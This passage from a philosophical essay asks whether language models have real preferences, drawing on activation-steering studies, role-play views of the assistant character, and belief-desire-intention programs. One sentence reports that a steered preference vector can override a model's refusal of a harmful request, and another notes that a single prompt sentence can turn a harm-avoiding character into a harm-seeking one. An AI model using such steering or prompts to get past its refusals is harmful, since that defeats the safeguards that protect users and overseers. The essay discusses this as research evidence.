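Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rank high, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to rank low. Adding the blissful vector to an activity raised its Elo rating by 212 points on average, and adding the hostile vector lowered it by 303. If two activities had been evenly matched, adding the blissful vector to one would raise its chance of being picked from 50% to about 77%, while adding the hostile vector would lower it to about 15%.

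### What steering shows about grounding

Designers can test whether the coffee agent's choices depend on its ordering by changing the ordering. Researchers can't edit a language model as precisely, but steering comes close because it changes an inner state while the wording of the options stays the same. The preference vector's effect is far too large and specific to be explained by general disruption of the model.

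A changed choice still doesn't show that the researchers changed what Claude values. The coffee agent's designers could get it to choose the kitchen over the shop by making it rank cost above quality. They could also leave its ranking alone and change the annotation on the kitchen's coffee from "bad" to "very good", which would give it a false description of the coffee. Steering an activity towards "blissful" might work in this second way, by making Claude represent the activity as more blissful. Similarly, a guest may decide to go to a party after hearing that it will be wonderful, without any change in what she likes about parties.

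The preference vector withstands this objection better, because its scores for the same tasks reversed when the character changed. But it also separates true statements from false ones, although the researchers trained it only on choices between tasks. It may therefore represent something broader than liking a task, such as whatever the current character would endorse.

Steering also shows what a state can do when researchers manipulate it, which may differ from what it does when they leave it alone. But the vector predicts the model's choices even when nobody intervenes. Together, the two findings are good evidence that something close to this state normally contributes to Gemma's choices between tasks. They don't show how hard Gemma would work on those tasks.

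The state may be a favourable attitude or only a position in a ranking. The utilities behind it come from comparisons, so they have no natural zero, like the coffee robot's estimates. But Gilg and colleagues report that the same vector can override a model's refusal of a harmful request, and a refusal doesn't compare the request with anything else. This suggests the state is closer to being for or against something than the coffee robot's ordering was.

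Sofroniew and colleagues report functional emotions, meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on those of people with an emotion, with representations of the emotion behind them. They stress that this doesn't imply that the model experiences anything. A functional emotion might count as the affect that Malle requires if affect need not be felt, but it would be an unusual kind. The vectors track the emotion that is relevant at each point in the text, whoever has it, and the researchers found no lasting activity that represents the assistant's own mood. The model can only retrieve what it represented earlier in the conversation.

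### A character's preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues compare a language model to a novelist and the assistant to a character in the novel. Developers train the model to write a character who is helpful, honest and harmless, and the model fills in the rest of the character from what it learned about people and fictional machines. On this view, "I prefer tea" is a line of dialogue, and any preference for tea belongs to the character.

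Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was one politician or another and fitted utilities to its choices in each role. The correlation between the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, but between those for Sanders and Donald Trump it was only 0.13. One model can evidently produce many sets of preferences, so a coherent set doesn't show that the preferences belong to the model, and may show only that the model can keep a character consistent.

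Gilg and colleagues compared seven characters played by the model and found no clear sign of preferences that persisted through all of them. However, the preference vector they had found for the assistant also controlled the other characters' choices, moving the average probability of choosing the steered task from about 5% to about 95%. The vector even weakly predicted the preferences of the evil character, which were on the whole slightly opposed to the assistant's.

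The characters seem to share some of the machinery for representing preferences but to differ in what they prefer, much as a novelist might use the same understanding of ambition to write a saint and a murderer. This is evidence against a hidden agent with its own tastes behind the characters, at least in these models, but it leaves open whether a character can value anything.

Sherlock Holmes values the truth only in the stories, and his desires have no effects outside them. But when a program passes the assistant's output to a booking system, somebody gets a real ticket. If a state that represents what the assistant favours selected the ticket, that state grounded a real action, even if the assistant is best described as a character. Users also rely on these outputs in ways that readers don't rely on Holmes. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, points out that chatbots already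 provide vital health information and that it may sometimes be better to trust them than other people. Anyone who treats their words as fiction has to explain how people could learn from them.

The role-play view does threaten the stability of the valuing. If one sentence in a prompt can replace a character that avoids harm with one that seeks it, neither set of preferences is characteristic of the model in the sense that Sayre-McCord and Smith require. An actor who plays a murderer can usually step out of the part and say what he thinks of it. A language model can also comment on a part it has played, but it does so as the assistant, which is the role it plays by default.

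A related doubt is that a model's preferences may simply be other people's. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a test of this using two invented currencies, tenits and tanas. The researchers tell models that the currencies are worth exactly the same but that people treat them differently, then have them choose between amounts. A model with no stake in either currency should ignore what people prefer, unless it has reason to expect their preference to affect it.

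### Does it have beliefs and desires at all?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide the question into whether the models have inner representations and whether they have dispositions to act. On the first, they argue that the models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation. These theories differ on whether representation depends on what information a state carries, what causes it, whether its structure matches what it represents, or whether it has the function of representing it.

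The steering experiments strengthen the case that models represent what they favour. The models show only some of the dispositions that usually go with preferences. They choose tasks fairly consistently and carry them out, but they don't write better when an outcome they rank highly is at stake, and their answers can depend on the order of a scale. Dennett's intentional stance therefore supports saying that these models prefer some tasks to others, but gives much less support for saying that they want to save lives in Japan. On a layer account, the preference vector could be the inner state, though it isn't yet clear whether it has enough of the usual effects.

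Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have intentions of those kinds. If they are right, a language model that outputs "I prefer tea" isn't reporting anything, so the output can't be a false report.

That would be a serious problem for surveys of models' opinions, but it matters less for experiments on choice. When Wang and colleagues' models answer "A", they go on to do task A, so the letter has an effect even if it means nothing. Psychologists likewise learn what a rat prefers from which lever it presses more, though the rat doesn't mean anything by pressing it. The sceptic could reply that a rat gets food, whereas a model that completes a task gets nothing it could have wanted. The disagreement then shifts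 from the meaning of words to whether a disposition to choose can be a preference without some further good for the chooser.

### Putting the model inside a belief-desire-intention program

A designer can add the separate lists of beliefs, desires and intentions that a language model lacks. A program would keep these lists in plain English and call on the model to propose options, compare them and write explanations. The agents discussed in *AI Wellbeing* are already partly like this, because their records include sentences beginning "You desire that".

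An observer could then read what the program is supposed to want, but would still have to check whether the sentence affects its choices. Suppose the list of desires contains "You prefer good coffee to cheap coffee" and the program sends the list to the model whenever it has to choose. If the designer reverses the sentence and the program starts going to the kitchen instead of the shop, the sentence grounds its choice. If it still goes to the shop, the model is choosing on some other basis, perhaps the order of the options or a tendency from its training. Researchers could also steer the model's activations without changing the sentence. If that changed the choice, the choice would be partly grounded in something outside the list.

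The stores can make a program look more coherent than the model inside it. If tea and coffee were offered in random order on ten mornings, a model that always picks the first option would choose tea about half the time. Suppose a program instead asks the model once, records the answer as a preference and follows that record. If tea came first on the first morning, the program will choose tea on all ten. It will pass any test for cycles or order effects, because it no longer consults the model. Its consistency is real, but it comes from something like an intention, as when someone settles on one of two equally good cafés without liking it any better.

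Storing the reasons for a choice would also help with explanations. The coffee agent's explanation function could not explain why the agent ranked quality first. A language model will produce an explanation whether or not the reason it gives influenced the choice. If a program recorded its reasons before acting and based its choice only on those, its designers could remove a reason to test whether it had affected the choice. They would still be relying on the model to weigh the reasons.

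In the earlier programs, the belief that good coffee is worth 10 was only a fixed number, because nothing could count against it. A program with a language model could read a complaint that the shop underpays its staff, treat this as bearing on whether its coffee is worth buying, and revise the belief. Whether it would be responding to a reason depends on what else makes it revise. If it lowered the value it assigned to the coffee just as readily when someone reversed the order of the rating scale, the complaint would have affected it only as another change in the prompt.
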